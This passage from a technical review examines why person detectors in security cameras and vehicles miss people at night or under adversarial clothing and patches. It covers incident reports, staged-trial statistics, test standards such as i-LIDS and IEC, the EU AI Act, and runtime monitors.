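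The separate class could also make an attack less silent. If the detector misses the person but reports a patch, that report can prompt a check of the camera. This would work only if ordinary bags, logos and reflective clothing did not cause too many false reports.

Strack and colleagues conclude that thermal attacks are less dangerous than researchers had believed. Their results support this for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, but Strack and colleagues don't describe an attack designed to defeat it. The test set was also small, with 154 people in 84 images.

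Hu and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures of their own attack, which cut the attack's simulated success rate at hiding people on one dataset from 86% to 28%. To test a better-informed attacker, they then optimised the attack again against the retrained detector. The success rate rose to 37%, still well below 86%. The attacker used the same type of patch both times, so the test does not cover a new kind of attack. Another defence, which tried to restore the original picture before detection, left the success rate at 66%.

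For near-infrared cameras, Niu and colleagues suggest training on pictures that contain their attack, but they did not test this. Their random and uniform controls are a good reason to also include many more people and kinds of clothing in the training data. This might reduce accidental misses too, since someone's clothes may happen to differ from those the detector was trained on.

Their other proposal, also untested, is to mount the lamps away from the lens. The attack depends on surfaces that reflect light back to the lamps, and that light would then no longer go straight into the camera. Separate lamps take up more space and can cast shadows that the camera sees. They would also do little for a detector as fragile as the tuned one, because one of the uniform changes that hid most people from it in simulation did not depend on the position of the lamps.

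### Removing patches from the picture

Some defences detect a suspicious patch and remove it before the detector receives the picture. Zheng and colleagues compared eleven defences against thirteen attacks, all in visible light. The best defence raised average precision for people under hiding attacks from 31% to 77%, although its lowest result was 56%.

Attackers who know the defence can often get around it. Several defences lost much of their benefit against attacks that Zheng and colleagues designed to bypass them. One defence, PAD, remained relatively effective, but it took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for live video. In tests with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image, which can cause the detector to miss them.

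Zheng and colleagues tested printed patches in 540 frames at several distances, angles and light levels. Attacks worked better and defences worse as the light dimmed. This is a concern for cameras that rely on amplified visible light at night, but it may not apply to near-infrared or thermal cameras, which they did not test.

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee instead. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one of them, DetectorGuard, as the first detector framework with provable protection against patches that hide objects. DetectorGuard reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1%. Within its stated limits, the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, but it covers only objects for which the software can complete the proof.

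The guarantee of a certified defence also holds only if the patches are limited in size and number. Zheng and colleagues tested defences within such limits, using a single patch and YOLOv3 as the detector. They measured an average precision of about 69% for two certified defences and 87% for the best uncertified ones. The guarantee would probably not cover an attacker who alters most of their clothing, as in the near-infrared study.

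## Incident reports: what deployed systems reveal about misses

The experiments described so far used test images, volunteers and publicly available detectors. Incident reports, such as company statements, police records and regulators' files, describe systems in real use. They can prove that a deployed system missed something, and sometimes they explain why, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate because most silent misses never become incidents.

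### Why incident counts give no miss rate

Incident reports include a silent miss only if somebody learns of it from another source, such as a broken lock or a guard who happens to meet the intruder. An intruder who crosses the yard unnoticed and takes nothing will not appear in them.

False alarms are much more likely to be recorded than misses, because each one prompts somebody to check. Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that in October 2025, software that searches security video for guns mistook a 16-year-old student's bag of crisps for a weapon, which brought police to the student.

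The expected number of recorded misses is

*K* = *N* × *m* × *q*

where *N* is the number of people who came, *m* the miss rate and *q* the chance that a miss comes to light. Suppose 20 intruders visit one site in a year, the detector misses 5% of them, and the owner learns of every miss. Another site has 200 intruders, misses half of them, and learns of 1% of the misses. Both sites record one incident a year, although one detector is ten times worse than the other.

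Darkness probably lowers *q* as well as recall, since fewer people are around to notice an intruder at night. If a detector misses 100 people by day and 100 at night, and witnesses expose half of the daytime misses but a tenth of the night-time ones, the record will contain 50 daytime incidents and 10 night-time ones, and a reader could easily conclude that the system works better in the dark.

### The shooting at Antioch High School

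On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed one student, injured others and then killed himself. The school used software from Omnilert, the same product that later reacted to the bag of crisps. If the software finds a gun in security camera video, it sends a picture and a short clip to a person, who checks whether the threat is real.

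Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reports that the software raised no alarm for the attacker's gun, though a district spokesman said it did detect the guns of police officers who arrived afterwards. The shooting took place indoors during the school day, and nobody has blamed poor light. The case is relevant here because so many witnesses saw what the system missed.

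The school district and Omnilert gave different explanations for why the system did not raise an alert. According to Musa in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, district officials said the attacker was too far from the cameras for the software to identify the gun. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the gun was not visible from the cameras and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized".

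In a later statement, which WPLN News published in full, Omnilert said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. The company also said that, as far as it knew, the attacker had kept the gun hidden until the shooting.

"Too far away" suggests that the gun was in the picture but too small, while "not visible" means it was not in the picture at all. Distance could matter, since in a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers a 90-degree view, a handgun 18 centimetres long is about 35 pixels long at 5 metres and only about 9 at 20 metres. But neither the district nor the company gave the gun's distance from the camera or its size in the picture.

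Each explanation calls for a different remedy:

| Why the software raised no alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gun was outside the picture | More cameras, or a camera pointed elsewhere |
| The gun was under clothing or in a bag | Another kind of sensor, such as a metal detector |
| The gun was in the picture but too small | A closer camera, a longer lens or more pixels |
| The gun was large and clear enough, but the software did not recognise it | Better training or a lower threshold |

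In all four cases, the operator would have received nothing. Telling the cases apart matters because a better detector would not help if the camera was pointing the wrong way, and more cameras would do little for a detector that fails to recognise guns in plain view. Lowering the threshold can also increase false alarms. After a weapon scanner (not a camera) at a school in Utica, New York, missed a knife later used to stab a student, the district raised the scanner's sensitivity and the rate of false alarms doubled, according to a federal complaint that Gizmodo describes.

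Omnilert cites the alarms for police guns, including one from the cafeteria camera, as proof that the system was fully functional. The alarms do rule out a dead camera or a broken alert link. But they are weak evidence that the software would have recognised the attacker's gun, because the officers may have stood closer to the camera or held their guns in view for longer. The cafeteria camera's recording would be much better evidence, because a reviewer could check whether the attacker's gun was in the picture and how many pixels it covered.

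A student who survived the shooting, Antonyous Henin, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), he alleges that the product was defectively designed, that Omnilert failed to warn of known limitations, and that the installer negligently configured and positioned the cameras. No court has ruled on these claims. Even if the software worked as designed, Omnilert could be liable if it did not tell the school how much the results depend on camera position, distance and lighting.

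### Pedestrian braking on unlit roads

None of the incidents described here involves a fixed security camera that missed something at night for a confirmed reason. Evidence on darkness is better for vehicles, because insurers know how many cars are on the road and the police record many crashes whether or not a detector worked.

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars with and without a system that detects a pedestrian ahead and applies the brakes. All the cars were models that offered the system as an option. One of her methods compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year (one car insured for one year). If cars without the system had 20 crashes in 100,000 vehicle years and cars with it had 15, the rate would be 25% lower with the system. The comparison still works if the police never hear of some crashes, as long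 as this happens equally often in both groups.

Her other method compares pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect, so it needs no count of vehicles. If cars without the system had 45 pedestrian crashes for every 100 crashes of the other type, and cars with it had 30, the system would have cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by a third.

Pedestrian crash rates were 27% lower for cars with the system across nearly 1,500 crashes, according to *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) from IIHS, the insurers' research institute where Cicchino worked. Cicchino also had lighting details for nearly 650 crashes. The system cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night, but made no difference in the dark without street lighting.

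This result fits the loss of recall in dark test images, but a crash study measures the whole system, and a car can detect a pedestrian and still brake too late. The braking systems also had no measurable benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more. Many unlit roads are fast, so speed may explain part of the failure. Only some of the 650 crashes happened in unlit places, so the study could also have missed a small benefit there.

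Track tests support darkness as one of the causes, because they changed only the lighting. IIHS repeated its standard daytime pedestrian test in full darkness with eight small SUVs. With low-beam headlights, ratings generally fell from the highest of three levels to the lowest. The one car that used only radar did about as well as in daylight, although it had been the worst in the daytime test. Good headlights were not clearly linked to better results. The crash study covered 2017 to 2020 models, and some of the better systems in the track tests were too new to be included, so the study's figures may not apply to current cars.

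### Night crashes with hands-free driving

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has also investigated night-time crashes of Fords using BlueCruise, a driver assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. It found that the system's limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at highway speed and in night-time lighting appeared to be a factor. The investigation also covers near misses, so its record could include failures that caused no harm.

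In two fatal crashes, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode drove into a stationary vehicle. NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and night was probably beyond the cars' collision avoidance systems. One of the Fords was travelling at 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone, and the agency judged that at 45 the systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact. Darkness was therefore one of several factors, and two crashes are too few to separate their effects.

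### Whether the car warned its driver

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. It includes software that should detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. If the warning works, it alerts the driver to a failure that would otherwise be silent.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD software in an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's answers, the agency also found crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency describes these results as concerns and has not reached a final finding.

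The investigation is about glare, fog and airborne dust rather than low light. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness. It also writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits. They were in a similar position to a guard who sees an empty list of alarms, although a driver can also look at the road.

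Even with a legal duty to report crashes, the count may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Reports can also be slow. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the warning software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

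Nobody can calculate a failure rate from nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles alone. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the distance driven each month with FSD switched on, which would give crashes per mile. A miss rate would also require the number of times the cameras were impaired, including times when an attentive driver braked and there was no crash. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gives Tesla until 23 September 2026 to supply the details of each crash.

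### What an incident log needs to record

The details NHTSA requested for each crash are a good starting point for a security camera's incident log. It asked for the time and place, the software version, the number and type of visibility warnings, and the time between the last warning and the impact. It also asked for the vehicle's logs and for video with and without the software's annotations. After the Ford crashes, NTSB likewise called for requirements to record crash data.

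A fixed camera has no impact to mark the moment of failure, so its log has to cover quiet periods too:

| What to record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Light level, exposure time and gain | The light level alone does not determine how much light the sensor collected |
| Camera mode and whether the lamps were on | Colour and near-infrared pictures need separate miss rates |
| Software version, operating threshold and alarm rules | Engineers can reproduce the decision |
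| All boxes, including those below the threshold | A low score can be fixed with a lower threshold, but a missing box cannot |
| Raw video, including periods without an alarm | It shows whether the person was in the picture |
| Independent evidence of who was there | Without it, nobody knows which quiet periods contain a miss |

Video takes up the most storage. At 2 megabits per second, one camera produces about 22 gigabytes a day, or 650 gigabytes in 30 days. Recording only when the detector reports something would save most of this space but leave no footage of complete misses. Because compression can remove faint figures, a site should also keep some uncompressed frames. Video is also the best way to recognise an adversarial attack afterwards.

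Independent evidence can come from door contacts, access cards, guard patrols or a different kind of sensor. The site should use these records, rather than the camera's alarms, to choose which periods to review. If a door contact records 50 entries at night and the detector reports a person at 30 of them, the miss rate at that door is 40%, with a plausible range of about 28% to 54%, assuming the entries are independent. The figure applies only to people who use that door, and a lamp above it may make them easier to detect than somebody climbing the far fence. To measure misses at the fence, where hardly anyone goes at night, the site would have to send people there.

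## Staged trials and audit rules: how a site can test its system

A site can measure its misses with a staged trial. Volunteers cross the scene on a known schedule, and a tester compares the schedule with the alarms, counting each crossing without an alarm as a miss.

### Running the trial

Before the first crossing, the tester should write down the schedule, the camera settings, the operating threshold and the alarm rules, and decide what will count as a detection. None of these should change until the trial is over, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani kept their thresholds fixed. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a drone study, also fixed its scoring rule before scoring its own footage, which came from a site and a camera that were new to the detectors. The guards should not know the schedule, because a guard who expects a walker at ten past two may spot the walker on the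 screen without an alarm.

The tester also needs a time limit for matching alarms to crossings. *The i-LIDS User Guide* (Home Office, 2011), which describes a British government test for video analytics, allows a system ten seconds from the start of an intrusion to raise an alarm. Any later alarm counts as false.

A long time limit can make a detector that misses everyone look better than it is. Suppose a camera raises six false alarms an hour at random times. The chance of at least one falling within a ten-second window is 1.7%, but for a one-minute window it is 9.5%. Over 60 crossings, a detector that missed everyone would be credited with about one detection using the short window and about six using the long one. To measure how often false alarms would count as detections, the tester can schedule slots in which nobody crosses and count the alarms in them.

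### How many crossings are enough

If the true detection rate is *p* and the crossings are independent, the chance that the system detects all *n* crossings is *p*<sup>n</sup>. A system that detects 90% of crossings has only a 4.2% chance of detecting 30 out of 30, so a perfect score in a trial of that size is good evidence that the true rate is higher than 90%.

The usual convention is to rule out every rate at which the result would have had less than a 5% chance. The lowest rate that remains is the one for which *p*<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so the 95% lower bound is

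*p* = 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Crossings, all detected | Detection rate the result supports |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

An installer may test only ten crossings before handing over a system. Even if the system detects all ten, it could still miss one crossing in four. Demonstrating a 99% detection rate takes ten times as many crossings as demonstrating 90%.

A rule that requires a perfect score will also fail many good systems. A system that detects 99% of crossings has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 30. The tester may then be tempted to repeat the trial until the system passes, which makes the bound invalid. A better rule allows one miss from the start. At most one miss in 46 crossings still supports a detection rate of 90%, and the 99% system passes this trial 92% of the time. To support 95% with one miss, the trial needs 93 crossings.

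The same reasoning works in reverse when a detector finds nobody. The upper bound on its detection rate is then

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors found none of the 337 people in the darkest wilderness images, which puts an upper bound of 0.9% on the detection rate. But those people appeared in only 101 images, and people in the same image share its light and background. If the detectors tended to miss everyone in an image for the same reason, the number of independent trials was closer to 101, and the bound rises toward 2.9%. The difference hardly matters here because both figures are close to zero.

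### Why 50 frames are not 50 trials

Frames from a single crossing are too alike to count as separate trials. Counting them that way matters much more when a detector does well. If it finds one walker in all 50 frames of a ten-second crossing, the formula seems to support a detection rate of at least 94%, even though the frames are weak evidence of whether it will detect the next person.

A standard correction estimates how many independent frames a set of similar ones is worth:

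*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the total number of frames and *m* is the number per crossing. The correlation *ρ* measures how alike the results are for two frames of the same crossing, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 crossings of 50 frames each and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,500 frames provide only as much information as about 37 independent ones.

*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* shows how misleading similar frames can be. In HIT-UAV, a public collection of thermal drone images, the published training and test sets both contain frames from the same stretches of recording. Keeping whole stretches out of training cut the estimated recall by more than half at the same false alarm target.

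A tester should count each crossing as one trial, and as a success only if the complete system raises an alarm. If one guard crosses 30 times in the same jacket within two hours, the result applies mainly to that guard on that night. Having ten volunteers each cross three times, on different nights, would be much more informative.

### Conditions that need testing together

Testing one condition at a time, such as darkness first and then rain, saves effort but can miss a failure that occurs only when two conditions coincide. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a vehicle study, found such a failure.

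Researchers mounted emergency lights on a parked car and filmed it with a phone from five metres away. As daylight faded, they recorded ten 30-second videos at 15-minute intervals, once with the lights off and once with them on. They then ran four detectors on every frame and measured how much the confidence score for the car varied at each light level.

All four detectors kept high scores in the dark with the lights off, and in daylight with the lights on. Scores became unstable mainly when it was dark and the lights were flashing. For Faster R-CNN, the lowest score with the lights on was 0.95 at the brightest level and 0.59 in complete darkness. (The brightest reading, 160,000 lux, is higher than direct sunlight normally gives, so the light meter may have been wrong.)

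At a threshold of 0.6, the car would have disappeared from some frames when the lights were on in the dark. Someone who tested the lights only by day, and darkness only with the lights off, would have missed this problem.

In another recording by Feldman and colleagues, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate as the flashing lights. This is good evidence that the flashing caused the instability. They also added tracking software, but it did not make up for the lost detections.

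The light-level experiment used one car, one camera and one distance, so it cannot show how often such failures happen or how large they would be for people. But fenced sites have flashing lights too, on patrol vehicles and alarm sirens, and any site with them should switch them on for some of its night-time crossings. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) measured how scores also vary with a person's position relative to the camera, including distance, viewing angle and camera height.

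### A test plan for a fenced site

Suppose a camera covers 50 metres of ground inside a fence. A first plan might vary six conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | Dusk, lit by street lamps, unlit |
| Distance | 10 m, 25 m, 50 m |
| Clothing | Dark, pale, reflective vest |
| Posture | Walking, crouching, crawling |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog |
| Camera mode | Colour, near-infrared |

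The staged crossings need to vary in distance and clothing because both can affect detection. In a study of night surveillance with a near-infrared camera, Swardika found that a person's distance from the camera was decisive for detection, and that the infrared lamp could leave people too dark or too bright. Volunteers on a dark site may wear safety vests, which can make the test too easy. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* tested two detectors on a motionless person viewed from a drone at a height of 60 metres or more. The detectors rarely ranked the person among their 16 most likely finds when the clothes were earth-coloured, but often did when the same person wore a bright vest. The plan needs crossings both with and without a reflective vest, because on a near-infrared camera the vest could instead dazzle the sensor.

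The six conditions have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2, or 486, combinations. With 30 crossings for each, the trial needs 14,580 crossings. If volunteers can manage 20 an hour for six hours a night, that takes 122 nights. A fourth distance would add another 4,860 crossings, because each new level has to be tested with every combination of the other conditions.

The site can avoid most of this work by testing every pair of levels instead of every combination. A standard design called an orthogonal array does this with 18 settings. Each setting fixes all six conditions, for example a person in dark clothing crawling at 50 metres, unlit, in dry weather, with the camera in near-infrared mode. Every pair, such as "unlit" with "crawling", occurs in at least two of the 18 settings.

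| Plan | Crossings | Nights |
|---|---|---|
| All 486 combinations, 30 crossings each | 14,580 | 122 |
| 18 settings, 30 crossings each | 540 | 4.5 |
| 18 settings, 5 crossings each, then 46 more in each of the four weakest | 274 | 2.3 |

The last plan is probably the best choice for a site with a small budget. Five crossings are too few to establish a high detection rate, but they have a 97% chance of exposing a setting in which the system misses half of all people. The 46 further crossings, with one miss allowed, then test whether the system detects at least 90% of people in the settings that look most doubtful. The tester should not count the first five crossings toward the 46, because their results influenced the choice of settings.

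Pairwise testing would have caught the problem with the emergency lights, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. Any three of the three-level conditions have 27 combinations, so 18 settings must leave out at least nine. A tester worried about a specific case, such as someone crawling in the rain on an unlit night, should add it by hand. Testers can't schedule rain or fog, so the test nights will have to be spread over several months.

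The site should keep the results for each setting separate, because an intruder can choose when and how to cross. Somebody who finds a setting in which the system detects nobody could get past it every time. For the same reason, a perfect score with ordinary clothing puts no upper limit on how often an adversarial attack could succeed. The site could add crossings in clothes with unusual patterns or materials, with plain clothes of the same shape as a control. This would reveal a detector that fails on anything unfamiliar, but a determined attacker may still find something the volunteers didn't wear.

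### The British i-LIDS tests

Many buyers will prefer to rely on someone else's test. From 2006, the British government's benchmark for video analytics was the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS). In one scenario, which closely matches the fenced site above, actors entered the strip between two security fences, and a system had to raise an alarm whenever someone was there.

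The footage covered day, night, dawn and dusk, and rain, snow and fog. The actors walked, ran, crawled, rolled or carried a ladder. The labels also recorded possible causes of false alarms, including foxes, insects on the camera and the camera's switch between colour and monochrome. Manufacturers could buy two sets of recordings for development, while the government kept a third set private for the official evaluation.

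A later scenario used near-infrared and thermal cameras over a larger area and a jetty. At night, systems using the near-infrared camera had to detect people on the two larger areas only up to 250 metres, and the farthest zone did not count. The scenario for medium-wave thermal cameras had no such exemption. A buyer who saw only that a near-infrared product had passed would not know about this limit.

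The official result was a single score, calculated from recall *r*, precision *p* and a weight *α*:

*F*1 = (*α* + 1)*rp* / (*r* + *αp*)

For live alerts in the fence scenario, *α* was 0.65, so precision counted for more than recall. For systems that only trigger a recording, *α* was 75, so the score depended almost entirely on recall. False alarms matter less in recording systems because nobody has to respond at once.

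Like an overall recall figure, this score can hide a complete failure at night. Suppose the test footage contains 100 intrusions by day and 20 at night, and a system detects all 100 by day and none at night, with five false alarms. Its recall is 83%, its precision 95% and its score for live alerts 0.90. If it also detected half of the night-time intrusions, the score would rise only to 0.94. Manufacturers had to claim at least 0.7 to enter the evaluation. The Home Office did not publish the higher mark needed to pass, so outsiders cannot tell whether a system that detected nothing at night would have failed.

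The test was also easier than monitoring a real site in some ways. Manufacturers could tune their systems for each camera view. The people in the fence scenario took up 10% to 30% of the picture's height when they left the zone, or about 58 to 173 pixels, which is much larger than a distant figure on many sites. The evaluators also played recorded video into each system, so the test did not cover the buyer's own camera, lamps or exposure settings.

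The government stopped distributing the recordings on 30 November 2014, according to its guidance page *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*. The evaluation programme continued for some years under the agency now called the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), but BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme* states that the programme has since shut down. NPSA planned to consult on a replacement until April 2025.

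A current British certificate may cover a camera's resistance to cyber attack rather than its ability to detect people. NPSA's *Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems Evaluation Schemes* (2023) describes graded functional tests of perimeter detection products, which manufacturers pay for. A separate scheme assesses how well security products resist cyber attacks. NPSA's *CAPSS CSE Buyers Guide* (2025) warns that this scheme does not assure a product's operational function. A camera could therefore pass the cyber scheme and still miss a person in the dark.

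### The international standard

Parts of i-LIDS survive in the IEC standard for testing video analytics, published in February 2026. Its annexes reproduce i-LIDS scenarios, including the one with the two fences. The standard sets out three things to grade: simple capabilities such as classifying objects, complex ones such as detecting an intrusion, and the level of difficulty at which a system achieves them.

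Night is one of these degrees of difficulty, along with poor light, camera shake and partly hidden people. IEC includes it in a normative annex, so it is part of the requirements. The standard also has tests for abnormal video and for a device's self-checks. None of its headings mentions deliberate attacks or retesting after a software update.

Europe has adopted the IEC text without changes. National standards bodies must publish it by 30 April 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards by 30 April 2029. These deadlines do not require a warehouse to test its cameras. The standard becomes binding on a supplier mainly when a buyer, an insurer or a law requires it. Independent bodies, not the IEC, certify products. A buyer who requires the standard should request the night grade separately.

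### Nuclear sites in the United States

Federal rules require some sites with nuclear material to have an intrusion alarm, or another device or procedure, that detects unauthorised entry to the controlled area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a guide to the sensors and methods it accepts for this purpose.

NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* called the guide's third revision "technically out of date" and found that it did not account for new technologies that need different approaches to testing and acceptance. NRC has since proposed a fourth revision in its *Draft Regulatory Guide*. It has also published *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), which gives more detailed advice on installation, testing and maintenance.

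The criticism matters for cameras because a learned detector responds to appearance, whereas a traditional fence sensor responds to a physical disturbance such as vibration or a broken beam. A tester who always walks past the camera in the same uniform leaves most of the detector's possible failures untested.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses deliberate attacks most fully. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion"). Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate and has no specific requirements for darkness.

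Many security cameras will probably fall outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, several uses by the police, and safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. Software that reports only that somebody is in a yard does not identify anyone, so it is unlikely to count as high-risk at an ordinary warehouse. At a power station, that may depend on whether the intrusion alarm is a safety component.

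The duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The three sets of rules that deal directly with video analytics or AI leave different gaps:

| Rules | Darkness | Deliberate attack | Software updates |
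|---|---|---|---|
| i-LIDS | Night footage, but one overall score | Crawling, rolling and ladders, but no altered clothing | Approval applied to the system submitted |
| IEC standard | Night is a degree of difficulty | No heading on attacks | No heading on retesting |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No specific requirement | Measures against adversarial examples | Consistent performance throughout the system's life |

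A site that wants all three will have to put them in its own contract. For example, it could require a detection rate of at least 90% in each night setting it chooses, test crossings by people in unfamiliar clothing, and a new test after every update.

### Retesting after an update

An update can replace the detector, change its threshold or alter how the camera processes the picture, so an old test result may no longer apply. The British catalogue of approved equipment identified the tested version in at least one case. CPNI's *Perimeter Defender* entry for an Axis product specifies the camera chip and version 5 of the analytics software. A buyer who receives a later version would have no official result for it.

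Repeating the whole trial after each update would be expensive. If the site has stored the raw video of all 274 crossings, the supplier can run the new software on that instead. The tester can then compare the two versions crossing by crossing. This is more informative than comparing totals, because the old version missed five people and a new version that also misses five may miss different ones. The site should not let the supplier keep the recordings, since a detector tuned on them would score well on this test without being any better elsewhere.

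Replayed video cannot test a change to exposure, gain or lamp settings, because the recording was made with the old ones. Testing such a change requires new crossings. A reasonable minimum would be 30 live crossings in the weakest night setting after each update, enough to support a detection rate of 90% if the system detects them all. Regular live checks are also needed between updates to find new faults, such as a failed lamp or a spider's web.

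## Monitoring experiments: detecting a miss while the system runs

A staged trial measures how well a system works on the nights of the trial. A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs beside the detector every night and warns when the detector's output should not be trusted. Most monitors cannot observe a miss directly, so they measure something related to misses, such as the light level, the detector's internal calculations or the output of another sensor. The strength of that relationship limits how well a monitor can work.

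### Light meters and image-quality checks

The simplest monitor measures ambient light and warns when it is too dark for the detector. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend that search teams not rely mainly on a detector in conditions where it finds almost nobody. They point out that a drone can measure ambient light directly, so darkness is easy to check for. A fixed site could set its warning threshold from a staged trial. If the system passed at 2 lux and failed at 0.5 lux, the monitor would warn whenever the light fell below 2 lux.

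It is better to measure brightness separately at each place where people might cross than to rely on the average for the whole picture, which may hardly change as people walk towards a dark area. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) examined surveillance video of a group doing this. As the brightness around the people fell, the software counted too few of them in more of the frames.

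An ambient light meter also cannot detect whether a near-infrared camera's lamps are working. One solution would be to mount a pale board at the far fence and monitor its brightness in the picture, which would drop if a lamp failed.

These checks warn of bad conditions but don't identify particular misses. At an unlit site, a light warning could stay on from dusk to dawn, and the guard would learn nothing new from it. The warning would be more useful if it automatically triggered extra patrols or switched on a thermal camera.

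Image-quality checks work similarly but measure the picture itself. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested one on a detector that finds runways in synthetic images of aircraft landings. The monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied its pixel values are). It rejected the image if any of the four was outside its usual range in the training images.

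The detector made an error in 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The monitor rejected 19% of the images, and about 21% of those contained an error, so it did hardly better than rejecting images at random.

With medium or heavy noise added, the monitor rejected every image, although the detector was still right in 40% of the images with medium noise. A night camera at high gain produces noisy images all night, so a monitor that learned its limits from clean images might reject them all. But when a medium-strength blur imitating frosted glass caused errors in 39% of images, the same monitor caught fewer than one in six of those images.

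### Alarm fatigue

A monitor that gives many false warnings can make a site less safe, because operators start to ignore warnings that are usually false (alarm fatigue). Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 5% of good images. On a camera that analyses five images a second, this would cause 900 false warnings an hour. At one check a minute, each camera would cause three an hour, and an operator with 50 cameras would receive 150.

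The problem is worse because intruders are rare. Suppose again that a person is present in 1 of every 10,000 minutes, and that the detector misses half of these people. Even if the monitor catches every miss, it will give about 500 false warnings in 10,000 one-minute checks and, on average, only 0.5 correct ones, so about one warning in 1,000 will be correct.

No guard will inspect a yard 1,000 times to find one person. A monitor with this error rate should therefore trigger an automatic response, such as saving uncompressed video, lowering the operating threshold for a few seconds or pointing a second camera at the area.

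### Predicting missed people from two models

Novelty detectors flag images that differ from the training data. This doesn't always predict a miss, because a person detector can handle an unfamiliar image well and still miss somebody in a familiar one. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three novelty detectors with their own monitor, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a monitor gives a higher warning score to a random image with a missed person than to a random image without one, so guessing would score 50%. On familiar images, the novelty detectors scored between 52% and 54%, and the new monitor scored 93%.

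The new monitor learns from examples of misses. Zimmermann and colleagues ran YOLOv8 on 64,115 labelled photographs from COCO and marked a photograph unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. A person counted as found only if the matching box had a confidence score of at least 0.5. They used 90% of the photographs to train the monitor and the rest to set its threshold.

For each image, the monitor takes YOLOv8's internal features, the numbers that the network calculates on the way to its boxes. It also takes a summary of the same image from DINO, a general vision model that learned from unlabelled pictures. A further network converts these into two lists of 64 numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates their similarity:

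*s* = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises it for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones. In use, the monitor rejects any image with a similarity below 0.843.

DINO's features can contain clues that YOLOv8's features lack, for example that somebody is partly hidden. Another advantage of the design is that an image that produced meaningless features would almost certainly cause a warning, because two random lists of 64 numbers usually have a similarity within about 0.25 of zero.

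The table shows the share of people that YOLOv8 found in all images and in the images that each kind of monitor accepted:

| Test images | All images | Accepted by the best novelty detector | Accepted by the new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 64.3% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds of image | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

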